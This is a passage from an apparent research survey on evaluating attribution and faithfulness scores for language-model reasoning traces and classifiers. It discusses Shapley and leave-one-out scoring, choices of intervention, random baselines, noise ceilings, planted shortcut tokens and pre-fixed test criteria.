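They also take a lot of computation. A trace of 144 sentences has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so a program can only sample them. *SkillShapley* (2026), which scores the steps in written instructions for AI agents, computed exact values only for instructions with few steps. Many subsets of a trace are also text the model would never write, such as a conclusion without the work that led to it.

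### Scores graded on their own test

*SkillShapley* checked its Shapley values by deleting the top-ranked steps and measuring how fast the agent's performance fell. Performance fell faster than when steps were ranked by leave-one-out or at random. But Shapley values are also computed by comparing performance with and without each step, so the test partly repeats the measurement that produced the ranking.

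Zhou and Shah give an extreme case. One common test of a score is its rank correlation with the effect of deleting each word. They prove that leave-one-out gets a perfect 1.0 on this test, because it measures exactly that effect. They also point out that anyone can devise a test that guarantees a given score the top result, for example by grading other scores on how closely they match it.

Changing the test can remove much of this advantage. On a model that classifies film reviews, Zhou and Shah used a test that deletes words cumulatively, starting with the top-ranked ones, and also adds them back in the same order. A good ranking should make the prediction collapse quickly as words are deleted and recover quickly as they are restored. Leave-one-out scored 0.469, compared with 0.649 for LIME, which fits a linear model to many random deletions. A direct search for the ranking that did best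 on the test reached 0.720, and a random ranking scored 0.006. Leave-one-out did much worse once several words were missing, probably because the words interact.

Wei and colleagues' test of AttriCoT lies between these two, because it deletes units cumulatively but measures the same drop in log-probability as AttriCoT's score. AttriCoT ranks first the unit whose deletion causes the largest drop, so no other ranking can beat it after one deletion. Only the later deletions show whether effects measured separately predict their combined effect.

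### Using a different intervention

A more convincing test would change the text in a way that was not used to compute the score. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show how much the result can depend on the type of change. They had seven language models classify texts, kept the 20% of tokens that received the most attention from each model, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They counted how often the selected tokens preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size.

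For a Llama-3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the selected tokens beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figure was about 77% with both methods. Across 28 combinations of model and task, changing the method reversed the conclusion in five. Neither method was consistently stricter. On long film reviews, the same Llama model's selected tokens beat random ones more often with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

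For reasoning traces, the second intervention used to check a score should also measure the same kind of effect as the score. Changing the numbers in a step while keeping the later text fixed would therefore check a deletion score better than resampling would.

### Baselines and noise

Deleting almost anything from a text can damage a model's output, so a large drop after deleting the top-ranked steps is weak evidence that those steps matter more than others. Basu and Chakraborty tested step rankings for ten frontier models on six reasoning tasks. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, deleting the top-ranked steps had an effect of 0.95 on the usual scale, but this effect was larger than that of deleting a random set of the same size only 19% of the time. The usual measure and the comparison with random steps gave different results in 53 cases, and in 49 of them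 the ranking did well only on the usual measure.

A win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a ranking is worse than random, because the win-rate formula counts ties as losses. Ties are likely when a trace has few steps or when nearly every deletion changes the answer. The comparison still shows that the large raw effects were not specific to the chosen steps.

For long traces, the random steps should also match the chosen ones in length and in distance from the text being scored. Otherwise, the steps chosen by a score could outperform the random steps just because they are longer or more recent. Jin and colleagues checked for an effect of position by comparing RIFT with closeness to the answer.

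A test also needs a noise ceiling, like the one that Du and colleagues estimated for their judges. If two independent measurements of the same effects have a correlation of r, the highest correlation any score could have with their average is roughly

√(2r / (1 + r))

Jin and colleagues used this formula to estimate RIFT's ceiling. At r = 0.62, for example, it gives 0.87.

### Planted causes

All these checks compare one measurement with another. If researchers build a cause into the task, they can compare a score with the right answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to do this for text classifiers. Researchers add a special token to some training examples and let it determine the correct label. After training, they must check that the model relies on the token, because it might ignore the token and use something else. They then see whether a score ranks the token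 first.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied the idea to written explanations. It gave two copies of a model different false facts that led to the same answer. For example, when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one copy would say no because it had been told she was a researcher, and the other because it had been told she was a lawyer. For each copy, a good test of faithfulness should give a higher score to the explanation that matches that copy's false fact, which random guessing would do half the time.

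The tests included those that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. On simple factual questions, cutting the explanation short identified the right explanation 75.2% of the time for a Qwen model but 41.6% for a Gemma model. Replacing it with dots identified the right one 82.4% and 28.0% of the time, respectively. A result as low as 28.0% suggests that the test measured something other than faithfulness, such as how natural the wording was. On questions that required several facts, no test did significantly better than chance.

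These results are limited because the researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves and supplied the false facts in the prompt. On one of the four tasks, their check suggested that the models often hadn't adopted the false facts. The experiment also used whole explanations, so it doesn't show how well the same tests would rank the steps of a long trace.

Planted causes are usually simpler than real ones, so a score could pass an easy test and still fail on ordinary reasoning. Shah's two-step failure is a harder test because the steps interact. A fuller set of tests would also include two steps that can replace each other, and an early plan that affects the answer only through later text. These are the cases where the measures disagree in the invented trace.

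### Fixing the test in advance

Researchers who try many scores on the same prompts will probably find one that does well by luck. Before settling on RIFT, Jin and colleagues expected the best score to be effective resistance, which treats all the routes from a token to the answer as wires in parallel. On their first prompts, effective resistance had correlations of −0.14 and −0.01 with the effects of replacing tokens in two models, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 for RIFT.

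RIFT was tested on the new prompts only after the code and criteria were final. Its correlation on them was 0.53 for the first model and 0.63 for the second, so little of its original success was due to selection.
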